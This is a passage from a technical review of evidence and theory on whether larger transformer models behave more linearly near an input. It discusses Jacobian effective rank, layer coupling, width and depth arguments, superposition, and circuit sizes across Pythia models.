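Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, returned to ordinary Jacobians. They computed them for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives a single matrix that describes how a small change before the first layer alters the final state. They summarised this matrix by its effective rank. With σᵢ for its singular values,

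pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If 50 singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 50. If a few are much larger than the others, the effective rank is close to the number of large ones.

The effective rank was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama, 5.9 out of 2,560 in Gemma, and about 42 out of 4,096 in OLMo, although a second experiment in the same paper gave 55.5 for OLMo. Fernando and Guitchounts used the random starting weights released by OLMo's developers as an untrained control with the same architecture. The untrained model's effective rank was about 326, so the lower rank comes from training.

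OLMo's score fell from 326 to 42, a factor of about eight, although the paper describes the drop as two orders of magnitude. The true drop may be larger than eightfold, because the calculations for Llama and OLMo kept only the 512 largest singular values while multiplying the matrices, so no product could score above 512. A single untrained layer, measured without this limit, scored about 4,006.

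Their explanation for the narrowing involves non-normality. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, so its eigenvalues fully describe how much it stretches each direction. A non-normal matrix can greatly amplify a signal while moving it from one direction to another, even if all its eigenvalues are small. Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's average Jacobian into a normal part, which holds the eigenvalues, and a non-normal remainder. Removing the remainder from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4. In Gemma and OLMo it rose by similar factors, 6.6 and 5.7. Replacing the remainder in Llama with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216, so the narrowing depends on the particular structure that training produced.

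Effective rank measures how many directions matter for an infinitesimal push, so a low rank does not mean that a network is linear over any finite range. For example, a function of 4,096 inputs that outputs sin(10x), where x is one of those inputs, has a Jacobian whose rank is never above 1. At x = 0, the Jacobian predicts that a push of 0.01 to x will change the output by 0.1, which is nearly exact. For a push of 0.3, it predicts a change of 3, but the true change is 0.14. Conversely, a rotation of all 4,096 dimensions is exactly linear and has an effective rank of 4,096.

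Low rank could still help a surrogate of fixed size. If only seven directions mattered all the way through a network, 32 dimensions might be enough to follow them, and projection would discard little. But a low effective rank doesn't guarantee this, because it gives little weight to directions with moderate gain. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and a hundred of 5 has an effective rank of about 4, yet it still amplifies inputs along each of the hundred weaker directions fivefold. A surrogate that kept only the four strongest directions would miss nearly all of the weaker ones. If the concept of interest lies along one of those, the effective rank is little help in estimating how many dimensions the surrogate needs.

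The Jacobians also describe an unusual case, because Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's vector through each layer on its own, as if the text contained no other tokens. Attention then gives that token a weight of 1, whatever its vector is. Their Jacobians are exact for this case, but they leave out how a push changes the attention weights, an effect that the GPT-2 surrogate includes.

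Fernando and Guitchounts studied one size per family, so their results cannot show a trend with scale. The results do show why such a trend has to be measured within a family. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B have the same depth and width and nearly the same number of parameters, but their effective ranks differ by a factor of about six. Comparing a small OLMo with a large Llama could therefore show an apparent effect of scale that is due only to the difference between families.

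### Whether the Jacobian changes between inputs

If a layer has the same Jacobian at every input, it is exactly linear, apart from a constant. Comparing a layer's Jacobians across a range of inputs therefore tests its linearity over that range more directly than measuring their rank does. Skifstad and colleagues made this comparison in Gemma-2-2B and found that similarity was near 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in between.

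To compute the score, they keep the m largest singular values of each Jacobian and the output directions that belong to them. For two Jacobians W and X, with output directions U and singular values Σ,

similarity = ‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ (U_X Σ_X)‖∗ / (‖Σ_W‖ ‖Σ_X‖)

The numerator is the sum of the singular values of the matrix between the bars. It measures how much the two sets of output directions overlap and gives more weight to the directions with larger singular values.

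The input directions do not appear in this formula. Suppose one Jacobian copies x to the first output and ignores y, while another copies y to the first output and ignores x. Both write to the same output with equal strength, so their similarity is 1. But changing x changes the first output by the full amount under the first Jacobian and not at all under the second. A similarity of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a Jacobian from one text would predict 80% of the response on another.

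Skifstad and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen-2.5-3B and on two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and report that the same observations hold in all three. The two Llama models are the closest to a comparison within a family, although they belong to different releases, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3. The results are shown as grids at an early, a middle and a late layer, with one coloured cell for each pair of Jacobians. Skifstad and colleagues give no averages for these grids and report no trend with size. They claim that linear approximations work at a range of scales, which is compatible with the GPT-2 trend but would also be true if scale made no difference.

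Using the grids to compare model sizes would require deciding how to set m. According to the paper, the score becomes less sensitive as m approaches the width of the model, since any two complete sets of directions span the same space. Keeping m fixed corresponds to the fixed-size reading of "more accurate", while letting it grow with the width corresponds to the proportional reading, and the two could give different answers.

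A second part of their analysis comes closer to measuring the error itself. They define the remainder r as the part of a layer's response to a push δ that the Jacobian J misses:

r(δ) = layer(z + δ) − layer(z) − Jδ

Their theory assumes that each layer has a constant L such that ‖r(δ)‖ is at most ½L‖δ‖². With a larger L, the linear prediction gets worse faster as the push grows. They estimate L as the largest value of 2‖r‖/‖δ‖² over many observed deviations. In the two-number layer, this ratio is 1 for a push on x alone, about 0.71 for an equal push on both coordinates, and 0 for a push on y alone. An estimate from observed deviations can therefore be too low if none of them points in the worst direction.

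Measuring L in several sizes of one model family, with a correction for the length of the vectors, would provide direct evidence about the hypothesis. Skifstad and colleagues instead use L to derive a limit on how far the network can stray from a chosen path while a controller steers it. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual error stayed below that limit.

Success at steering is weaker evidence of linearity than L would be. The controller in this study measures the actual state at each layer and corrects for deviations, so it can reach its target even if the linear prediction is somewhat wrong. Other models may be easy to steer because they are nonlinear, for instance if a small push moves them past a threshold where their answers change completely. If larger models turned out to be easier to steer, we would still have to compare the predicted and actual effects of the pushes to tell whether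 those models are more linear.

### Alignment between layers

Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, found strong alignment between the directions that layers work along in more than 30 trained models. Fernando and Guitchounts found alignment close to chance, but the two studies compared different directions, so both results can be correct.

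Aubry and colleagues remove the part of the stream that passes through unchanged, so their Jacobian describes only what a layer adds. They decompose it as J = USVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions to which the layer responds, the columns of U are the output directions along which it writes, and S holds the singular values. They then take the top K directions of another layer, U′ and V′, and compute

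A = U′ᵀ J V′

If both layers have the same input and output directions, A equals the diagonal matrix of the first layer's K largest singular values. The coupling score is 1 minus the size of the difference between these two matrices, with that size usually divided by the sum of those singular values. A linear fit to the average coupling score across pairs of layers explained 80% of the variance in benchmark scores (R² = 0.8). Untrained models showed no such coupling, and in Pythia 6.9B and 12B it grew throughout training.

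Fernando and Guitchounts compare the 64 leading output directions of one layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. On their scale, random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of 0.016. Llama's average overlap was also 0.016, while trained OLMo reached 0.032.

Layers can have high coupling and low overlap at the same time. Suppose a layer adds a multiple of y to x and leaves y unchanged. Two identical layers of this kind have perfect coupling by the measure of Aubry and colleagues. The overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts measure is zero, because the first layer changes only x and the change made by the second depends only on y. Coupling measures how similar the layers' operations are, while overlap measures how much each layer's strongest outputs feed the next layer's most sensitive inputs.

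The studies also differ in what their Jacobians include. Fernando and Guitchounts's Jacobians contain the pass-through part, but removing it changed little in Llama, where the overlap rose to 0.019. In OLMo, the overlap rose to 0.060, with a peak in the middle layers. Aubry and colleagues computed their Jacobians on full prompts, with the other tokens present.

The remaining disagreement is about whether each layer's input directions match its own output directions. Aubry and colleagues assume they do, to explain why coupling should make the residual stream evolve in a simple way. Every layer would then stretch the stream along the same fixed axes, and the component along an axis with singular value s would grow by a factor of 1 + s at each layer. Fernando and Guitchounts measured this match in Llama 3.1 8B, with the pass-through part removed, and found that it stayed below about 0.2 in every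 layer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This simple account therefore does not seem to fit that model, at least when it processes a single token.

Aubry and colleagues also report that each token's path through the layers becomes straighter with training. They rescale every step along the path to length one and divide the number of steps by the straight-line distance from start to end, so a perfectly straight path scores 1. The average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones, so the trained paths are still far from straight. In a model with 32 layers, a path whose steps were all at right angles to each other would score √32, or about 5.7. An average cosine of only about 0.025 between pairs of steps would lower that score to 4.25.

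A straight path also differs from a linear response, because the path describes where the stream goes undisturbed, while the Jacobian describes how it responds when perturbed. This is why Aubry and colleagues can find that linearity increases during training while Razzhigaev and colleagues find that it decreases. Comparing model sizes by straightness score would require a correction for depth, because steps at right angles give a score of about 3.5 over the 12 layers of GPT-2 and 6 over the 36 layers of GPT-2-large.

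### Comparisons of size within a family

Aubry and colleagues list all four sizes of GPT-2, five of Pythia and several each of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 among their models, so they could have reported how coupling changes with size in each family, but they state no such trend. Across the whole collection, they found that coupling tracked benchmark scores more closely than the number of parameters, the depth or the width did.

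That result suggests that training quality may matter as much as size. Of the models listed, the small Phi-2 has an average benchmark score of 61.3, while the much larger Pythia 12B has 38.8. Within the GPT-2 family, scores rise with size, from 28.5 for the smallest model to 34.1 for the largest. If a network's internal regularity depends on how well it has learned its task, size would appear to affect regularity in GPT-2, but a large, poorly trained model would not show the same effect.

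The coupling score is hard to compare across model sizes because it depends partly on width. In their main analysis, Aubry and colleagues set K to one-tenth of the model's width. If two layers have no alignment and all K singular values are equal, A is close to zero and the score is about 1 − 1/√K. That is 0.89 for GPT-2 (K = 77) and 0.97 for Llama 2 70B (K = 819). Real singular values are unequal, which lowers both figures, but wider models would still tend to score higher without any alignment. This effect cannot explain the whole correlation with benchmark scores, because width alone correlates with them less strongly. A comparison within a family would need to subtract the score that unaligned layers would get.

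*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) compares models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5 family. It measures how closely the distances between a prompt's token vectors resemble distances along the branches of a tree. The number of parameters was a weak predictor of this resemblance, and the small average effect hid reversals between kinds of text. Among the models specialised for mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter version was less tree-like in every domain, with the largest difference on programming problems. Most of the visible effect of size appeared in the first few layers and at the end of the network. These results don't contradict the GPT-2 experiment, because tree-likeness is a property of the states and not of how the network responds to a push. But they show that an average over tasks, such as the one Nettasinghe and Joseph report, can hide opposite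 trends.

Some evidence from Pythia points the other way. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) examines how the curvature of a model's internal representations relates to how well they predict human brain activity. Lower curvature was associated with better predictions, but within a given stage of training the relation was consistent only in larger models such as Pythia-1B. The paper interprets this as a sign that scale stabilises a model's geometry, but also attributes it partly to a better signal-to-noise ratio in larger models. Noise could hide the same relation in smaller models, in which case the result would show only that the relation is easier to detect in larger ones. The paper also measures the curvature of the representations, not how quickly a linear prediction fails when a layer is perturbed.

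## Theoretical reasons for and against local regularity

Few measurements compare model sizes within a family, so theory may help indicate whether to expect a trend. Several theoretical results describe networks that become smoother or more linear as they grow. However, they concern different kinds of growth and regularity, and most apply to networks much simpler than a trained transformer.

### Width and linearity in the weights

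The best-known result concerns training. A network's output f depends on its input and on its weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied how a training step on one input, z, changes the output for another input, x. For a small step, this depends on

K(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z)

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. They called K the neural tangent kernel and proved that it stays constant during training as the width goes to infinity. Their proof assumes fully connected layers, random Gaussian starting weights, a smooth activation function, and a factor of 1/√width in front of each weight matrix. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that such a network trains almost exactly like its own first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights. If the learning rate is small enough,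 the gap between the two shrinks as 1/√width.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain this through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Their simplest example has one input x and a hidden layer of m units:

f = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

Each vᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the weights wᵢ. The gradient has m entries, each of order 1/√m, so its length does not depend on m. The second derivatives are also of order 1/√m, but each unit depends only on its own weight, so the Hessian is diagonal and its size is that of its largest entry, about 1/√m. Making the layer four times as wide therefore halves the curvature without changing the length of the gradient.

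The linear surrogates keep the weights fixed and change the activations, which are the input to the remaining layers. In the same example, the derivatives with respect to the input x are

f′ = (1/√m) Σ vᵢwᵢσ′(wᵢx)

f″ = (1/√m) Σ vᵢwᵢ²σ″(wᵢx)

At random starting weights, both sums have m terms with random signs, so both typically grow as √m, and the factor in front cancels this growth. The network becomes more linear in its weights as it widens but stays just as curved in its input. Lee and colleagues likewise write that wide networks are linear in their parameter updates "but not usually their inputs".

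Networks that learn useful features also leave this regime. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) considered many ways of scaling the initial weights and learning rate with width. They proved that every stable, nontrivial limit in this class either changes the features in the last hidden layer during training or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. In the kernel limit, the word vectors for American cities and states remained essentially random after training, whereas a network that learned features separated cities from states. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the analysis to adaptive optimizers such as Adam and concludes that pretraining has no benefit in the kernel limit, because fine-tuning a pretrained network would be no different from fine-tuning a randomly initialized one. Pretraining does help real language models, so they cannot be close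 to this limit.

### Width and linearity in the input

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) gives a result closer to what the surrogates require. It studies networks with random weights and the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It proves that the gradient with respect to the input barely changes within a large region around any given input, and that the remaining variation decreases with width. If trained transformers behaved this way, a wider model's Jacobian would predict the effect of a finite push more accurately.

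The theorem covers networks of fixed depth without attention, normalization or residual connections. The proof also assumes that the narrowest of the ℓ hidden layers has at least (Cℓ log d)^(240ℓ) units, where d is the largest width and C is a constant. Even with C = 1, a single hidden layer and d = 1,000, this minimum is more than 10²⁰⁰ units. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, so the effect could still appear at ordinary widths, but the theorem does not prove this.

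Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks keep this near-linearity after training. Their result still strengthens the case for an untrained control in the GPT-2 experiment, since random networks might become more linear with width even without training.

### A fixed push in a wider stream

Width could also help simply because a fixed push is small compared to a long vector. If the coordinates of the residual stream have a typical size s, a stream of width m has a length of about s√m. Yang and Hu give some support for this assumption. In their analysis, the coordinates of each activation vector behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution when the width is large, at any time during training. A push of length ε is then the following fraction of the stream's length:

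ε / (s√m)

Because normalization rescales the stream before each part of a layer, this fraction determines how far the push moves the input to that part. The linear effect is proportional to the fraction, and the leading error is proportional to its square. The error relative to the effect therefore falls as 1/√m, where m is the model's width, provided that the ratio of curvature to slope stays the same. A model of width 12,288 would then have a quarter of the relative error of one of width 768.

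This would favour larger models in any experiment with a fixed push, including the GPT-2 study, but it would not reduce the error from discarded dimensions.

The assumption about curvature is also doubtful for directions that the network has learned to use. Consider an MLP neuron that computes a weighted sum of the normalized stream, with a weight vector w of length 1. A push along a unit vector v changes the sum by about

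ε(w · v) / s

If w and v are unrelated, w · v is typically about 1/√m, so the change shrinks as width grows. But if training has aligned the neuron with the concept so that w · v = 0.5, the change is 0.5ε/s at any width. With s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the sum in an unrelated neuron changes by about 0.004 at width 768 and 0.001 at width 12,288, while the sum in the aligned neuron changes by 0.05 at both widths. Later layers probably respond to the concept directions in the GPT-2 study, so extra width may help less than the simple formula implies.

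### Depth

Deeper networks can divide their work into smaller steps. Suppose that a network has L layers of the form

x′ = x + g(x)/L

and that the second derivative of g is never larger than β. The linear prediction for one layer's response to a push of length δ is then off by at most βδ²/2L. By this measure, each layer of a 36-layer network is three times as linear as a layer of a 12-layer network. But the deeper network also has three times as many layers. If the push keeps its length and the errors all point the same way, they add up to

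L × βδ²/2L = βδ²/2

which does not depend on L. Depth makes each layer more linear without making the whole network more linear.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number, g(x) = x², and the undisturbed stream is 0 throughout. The Jacobian of every layer is then 1, so the linear prediction for a push of 0.1 is a final change of 0.1 at any depth.

| Layers | Error in the first layer | True final change | Error for the whole network |
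|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.1100 | 0.0100 |
| 12 | 0.0008 | 0.1110 | 0.0110 |
| 36 | 0.0003 | 0.1111 | 0.0111 |

The error for the whole network rises slightly with depth because the push grows on the way. In general, if each layer can stretch a push by a factor of 1 + α/L, the push can grow by a factor of about e^α over a deep network. Later layers then receive a larger push, and they also stretch the errors of earlier layers. Adding up both effects gives a worst-case error, as a share of a linear response that grows by the same e^α, of

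(βδ/2) × (e^α − 1)/α

The last factor is close to 1 when α is small, but 1.7 for α = 1 and 6.4 for α = 3. Farid found that training makes Pythia's layers stretch perturbations more, which suggests that this amplification matters in practice. The amplification is worse if the stretch per layer does not shrink as the network gets deeper. Bartlett and colleagues' bound on how far nearby inputs can spread apart in their random networks grows exponentially with the number of layers.

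The assumption that each layer contributes 1/L of the total has some empirical support. In their work on depth and loss, Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer rotates the residual stream in Pythia models. In the middle layers, the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. The first and last layers rotated the stream by much larger angles, which were similar in models of all depths, so the argument gives no reason to expect those layers to become more linear as models get deeper.

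Liu and colleagues also found only weak correlations between the updates of neighbouring layers, which suggests that the layers do not follow a smooth path in small steps. To test this idea, they trained toy residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network followed a smooth path and training had run long enough, the error fell roughly as the inverse cube of depth, an exponent of 3. For language models, they fitted an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models. This is closer to what they expect if similar layers average out one another's errors. The evidence is not conclusive, because toy networks on a smooth path also had exponents near 1 before training had finished.

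Older experiments with residual networks support the averaging view. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes how removing one block from a trained residual network only slightly reduced its performance, while removing a layer from a network without residual connections made it fail.

If this view is right, depth could improve a linear approximation, but only up to a point. Suppose each layer applies a shared function plus its own deviation. The curvature errors of the shared function point the same way in every layer and add up to a constant, as in the calculation above. If the curvature errors from the deviations point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only as √L, so after division by L they fall as 1/√L. Tripling the depth would then reduce the deviations' part of the error by about 42% and leave the shared function's part unchanged. Weak correlation between updates does not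 imply that their curvature errors are unrelated, so someone would have to measure those errors directly.

### Smooth functions need many parameters

A separate line of theory concerns the total number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a model must be to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the function's steepest slope. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n examples with d-dimensional inputs, and that it fits their labels more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for the noise, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least about

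√(nd/p)

About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but keeping the slope moderate takes about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional data, such as Gaussian data. Under this condition, a function with a small slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match random labels. If its slope is at most S, the probability that it fits all n labels is roughly e^(−nd/S²). A model with p parameters of limited size can represent about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/S², which rearranges to the bound above.

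Bubeck and Sellke also construct a smooth function that fits the data, which illustrates how a network could be complex globally and simple locally. They place a smooth bump at each data point, with a height equal to that point's label. This takes n(d + 1) parameters, because the description lists every point and its label. But near a data point only one bump matters, so describing that neighbourhood takes only one point and one label. The same theorem limits how far anyone can compress such a function without losing its smoothness. A smaller network trained to imitate a large smooth one is still subject to the bound for its own size, apart from a logarithmic factor, unless the large network is exponentially large.

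The theorem permits regularity in large models but does not guarantee it. It gives only a lower limit on the slope, so a model with far more than nd parameters can still be very steep. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, compared two simple kinds of network to show how much this depends on the model. In the first kind, the hidden layer keeps its random weights and training changes only the output layer. For common activation functions, the sensitivity of these networks to small input changes grows at least as the sixth root of the number of examples, however many units they have. The second kind is the linearized network from the tangent-kernel theory. With a symmetric activation function, its sensitivity falls to the limit of about √(nd/p) as parameters are added.

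The assumptions may also fail for language models. In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), Liu and Gore describe large-scale pretraining as close to a single pass through the data. A model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to fit the noise in it, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level avoids their conclusion. The bound also depends on the input distribution. Without assuming isoperimetry, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only the weaker bound √(n/p), under which about n parameters might be enough for a smooth fit.

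Finally, a moderate slope does not make a function linear. A fine zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a longer step, as with the earlier chain of short segments. In contrast, the random networks that Bartlett and colleagues studied are nearly linear but still fragile. A perturbation only about 1/√d the size of the input can flip the sign of the output because the slope is steep and nearly constant. A surrogate's accuracy depends on how much the slope changes, which the law of robustness does not cover.

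### Superposition

The main theoretical argument against the hypothesis is that larger networks may behave in more complicated ways near each input. Language models appear to represent more features than their residual stream has dimensions (superposition). At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so some features must overlap, and moving along one feature's direction also changes the values of the features it overlaps with.

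In a model of width m, two features with random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m. This favours wider models if the number of features stays fixed, and Liu and Gore argue that it explains why part of a language model's loss falls as 1/width. But the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others add up to about N/m, where N is the number of features. If a model with 1,000 dimensions has 10,000 features, each overlap is about 0.03 and the squares sum to 10. If a model with 4,000 dimensions has 80,000 features, each overlap falls to 0.016, but the sum rises to 20. A push along one feature in the larger model therefore has a smaller side effect on any other given feature, but a larger total side effect.

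The effect of overlapping features on a surrogate depends on what the layers do with them, because overlap alone does not make a network nonlinear. If the layers use thresholds to suppress small unwanted values, the features that pass the thresholds will differ between prompts, and so will the Jacobians. A surrogate built from 32 average directions would then miss more of the response.

Whether N grows faster than m is an empirical question, but there is evidence that larger models represent more features. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy model that has to learn several tasks with limited width. The optimal solution keeps the features with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within the task. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each has three features with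 importances of 1, 1/4 and 1/9. The utilities are 0.9, 0.225 and 0.1 for the common task, and 0.1, 0.025 and 0.011 for the rare one. A model of width 2 keeps only the top two features of the common task, while a model of width 4 keeps all three and the most important feature of the rare task.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks. The larger models represented more features of these tasks, and their training updates for different tasks interfered less. This interference, in which learning one task overwrites another, is different from interference due to superposition, so the result does not show that features overlap less in the finished model.

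Rare features could make a network more complex globally without affecting most local descriptions. A feature for an unusual programming language lengthens a full description of the network, but it may not affect how the model processes a film review. Whether local descriptions get longer as models grow depends on how many features are active, or close to active, near a typical input. If that number stays about constant, a surrogate of fixed size could remain accurate near such an input even if N increases quickly.

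### Redundancy and stable Jacobians

Nettasinghe and Joseph tentatively suggest that the GPT-2 trend occurs because greater width and redundancy stabilise the Jacobians around a prompt's path and lower the variance of the reduced model. They add that larger models may have better-formed concept directions, which line up with a few dominant directions of response. They state that their results do not prove this mechanism.

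The redundancy argument is plausible in principle. If m units contribute to the same response and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the error of their average falls as 1/√m. Adding more units would not reduce an error that they all share.

This mechanism should also produce a gradual improvement, which we can roughly check against the published correlations. The check treats each model's average Pearson correlation as if it came from a single gain curve, with prediction errors unrelated to the true gains. The smallest GPT-2's correlation of 0.68 then implies that the variance of the errors is about 1.16 times that of the gains. The expected correlations below assume that the error variance is inversely proportional to width, or to width times depth if layers also average out errors.

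| Model | Measured | Expected from width | Expected from width and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.68 (starting point) | 0.68 (starting point) |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.997 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Averaging over width fits GPT-2-medium well, but neither version comes close to the result for GPT-2-large. GPT-2-large is only 25% wider than GPT-2-medium, so any explanation based on a gradual effect of width would need an extremely steep dependence on width.

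Better concept directions could produce a sharper change. If the smaller models represent some concepts poorly, as they may in the MNLI task, a reliable direction could appear fairly suddenly once a larger model learns the concept. If this explains the improvement, it should disappear when the comparison is limited to concepts that all three models represent well.

Redundancy also competes with superposition for the same dimensions. In the toy model of Huang and colleagues, extra width is best used to store new features rather than duplicates of existing ones. If real networks use most of their extra width this way, little is left for the redundant copies that would stabilise the Jacobians.

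## Evidence from circuits in models of different sizes

Nettasinghe and Joseph changed the residual stream slightly and tested how well 32 dimensions predict the result. Circuit researchers make larger interventions, such as removing an attention head, and count the components that a task needs. A circuit is also a local abstraction, intended for one task, so comparing circuits from small and large models is another way to test the hypothesis.

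### How researchers find and score a circuit

The basic tool is activation patching, which swaps activations between runs on a clean and a corrupted prompt. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting a clean one into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

Researchers ablate a component, or remove its contribution, by replacing its output with zeros, with an average over many prompts, or with its value on a corrupted prompt (resampling). Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that zeros can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, so the damage may have little to do with the component's role. Resampling avoids this problem but needs pairs of matching prompts. The choice of replacement can change which circuit researchers find for the same model and task.

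Bayat Makou and colleagues use an algorithm called ACDC to find a whole circuit. It starts from the graph of all components and replaces the value passing along each edge with the corrupted value, one edge at a time. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

A common faithfulness score compares the circuit with the full model and with a model in which everything is ablated. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

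faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one in the model's output scores, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the fully ablated model. If the full model has a lead of 4, the ablated model −1 and the circuit 3, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that favour the wrong answer.

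Bayat Makou and colleagues instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the full model give every possible next token the same probability. If the full model gave the right token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.25 would mean that the circuit gave it 78%, and 0.56 would mean 57%. They also report how much of the model's accuracy the circuit keeps and what share of the model's edges it contains.

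### Circuit studies from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, most known circuits came from models the size of the smallest GPT-2 or smaller. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used the same methods to study how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. At the final token, Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs that can contribute to the output. Of these, 45, or 0.9%, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect, the contribution that reaches the output without passing through other components.

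This showed that the methods could run on a large model, but it is little evidence of a trend with size. The 45 components are only the end of the circuit, and the smaller Chinchilla models have no comparable circuit because they cannot do the task. When scored on the answer letter, the 7-billion-parameter version got 26% right, about chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version got 68%.

Lieberum and colleagues also tried to explain the heads that find the correct letter. On ordinary questions, these heads performed just as well when the researchers kept only three dimensions of the vectors that control where the heads attend. These dimensions partly represented an item's position in a list. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour. The very small description was therefore much less accurate on a slightly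 broader set of prompts than on the original ones.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made the first comparison across sizes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a coin to" with "Anna". The overall algorithm stayed the same across sizes and through training, even when individual components changed roles, but circuits in larger models needed more components. If the circuits were equally faithful, this increase counts against the fixed-error reading of "more accurate", under which a larger network should need a smaller description.

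Other work from this period showed why counting components is difficult. When researchers remove an important head, later heads sometimes change their output and make up for part of the loss. This self-repair was first found in the indirect-object circuit of the smallest GPT-2. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied the removal of three heads in that circuit that copy the right name to the output, and attributed 39% of the repair to two later heads. These two heads normally lower the score of a name that the model is already about to predict, so they have less to suppress once the copying heads are gone.

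*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text. Many heads in the later layers showed it, but removing them still caused a small loss.

Because of self-repair, two common ways of measuring a circuit's size can give different results. Suppose a task takes three steps and a network has four interchangeable heads for each step. One head per step is sufficient, so a pruning algorithm can return a circuit of three heads, but breaking the behaviour requires removing all four heads for one of the steps. If a larger network has eight heads per step, the added redundancy raises the number of removals needed from four to eight, while the smallest sufficient circuit still has three heads.

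### Retained edges in five Pythia models

Bayat Makou and colleagues extended this work to individual edges. In their main task, a copying test, the input is five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should produce the target. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three samples of each of five word sets. Four of the sets are frequency bands, and the fifth is a control that mixes them. The table gives averages for each model.

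| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Edges in full graph | Edges kept | Share kept | Divergence | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 0.25 | 84% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 0.29 | 96% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 0.32 | 98% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 0.52 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 0.56 | 90% |

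Across the five word sets, the share of edges kept falls from 29–32% in the smallest model to 2.5–3.2% in the largest, while the divergence from the full model rises from 0.23–0.27 to 0.51–0.65. The share falls mainly because the graph has 61 times as many edges in Pythia-1.4B as in Pythia-70M. The number of edges kept rises more than fivefold between these two models.

The circuits used to set the thresholds, all from the control words, allow closer comparisons because two pairs of models have nearly equal divergence.

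| Pair | Divergence | Edges kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and 410M | 0.284 and 0.285 | 1,396 and 3,444 | 12.2% and 4.3% |
| Pythia-1B and 1.4B | 0.485 and 0.499 | 939 and 2,097 | 9.4% and 2.6% |

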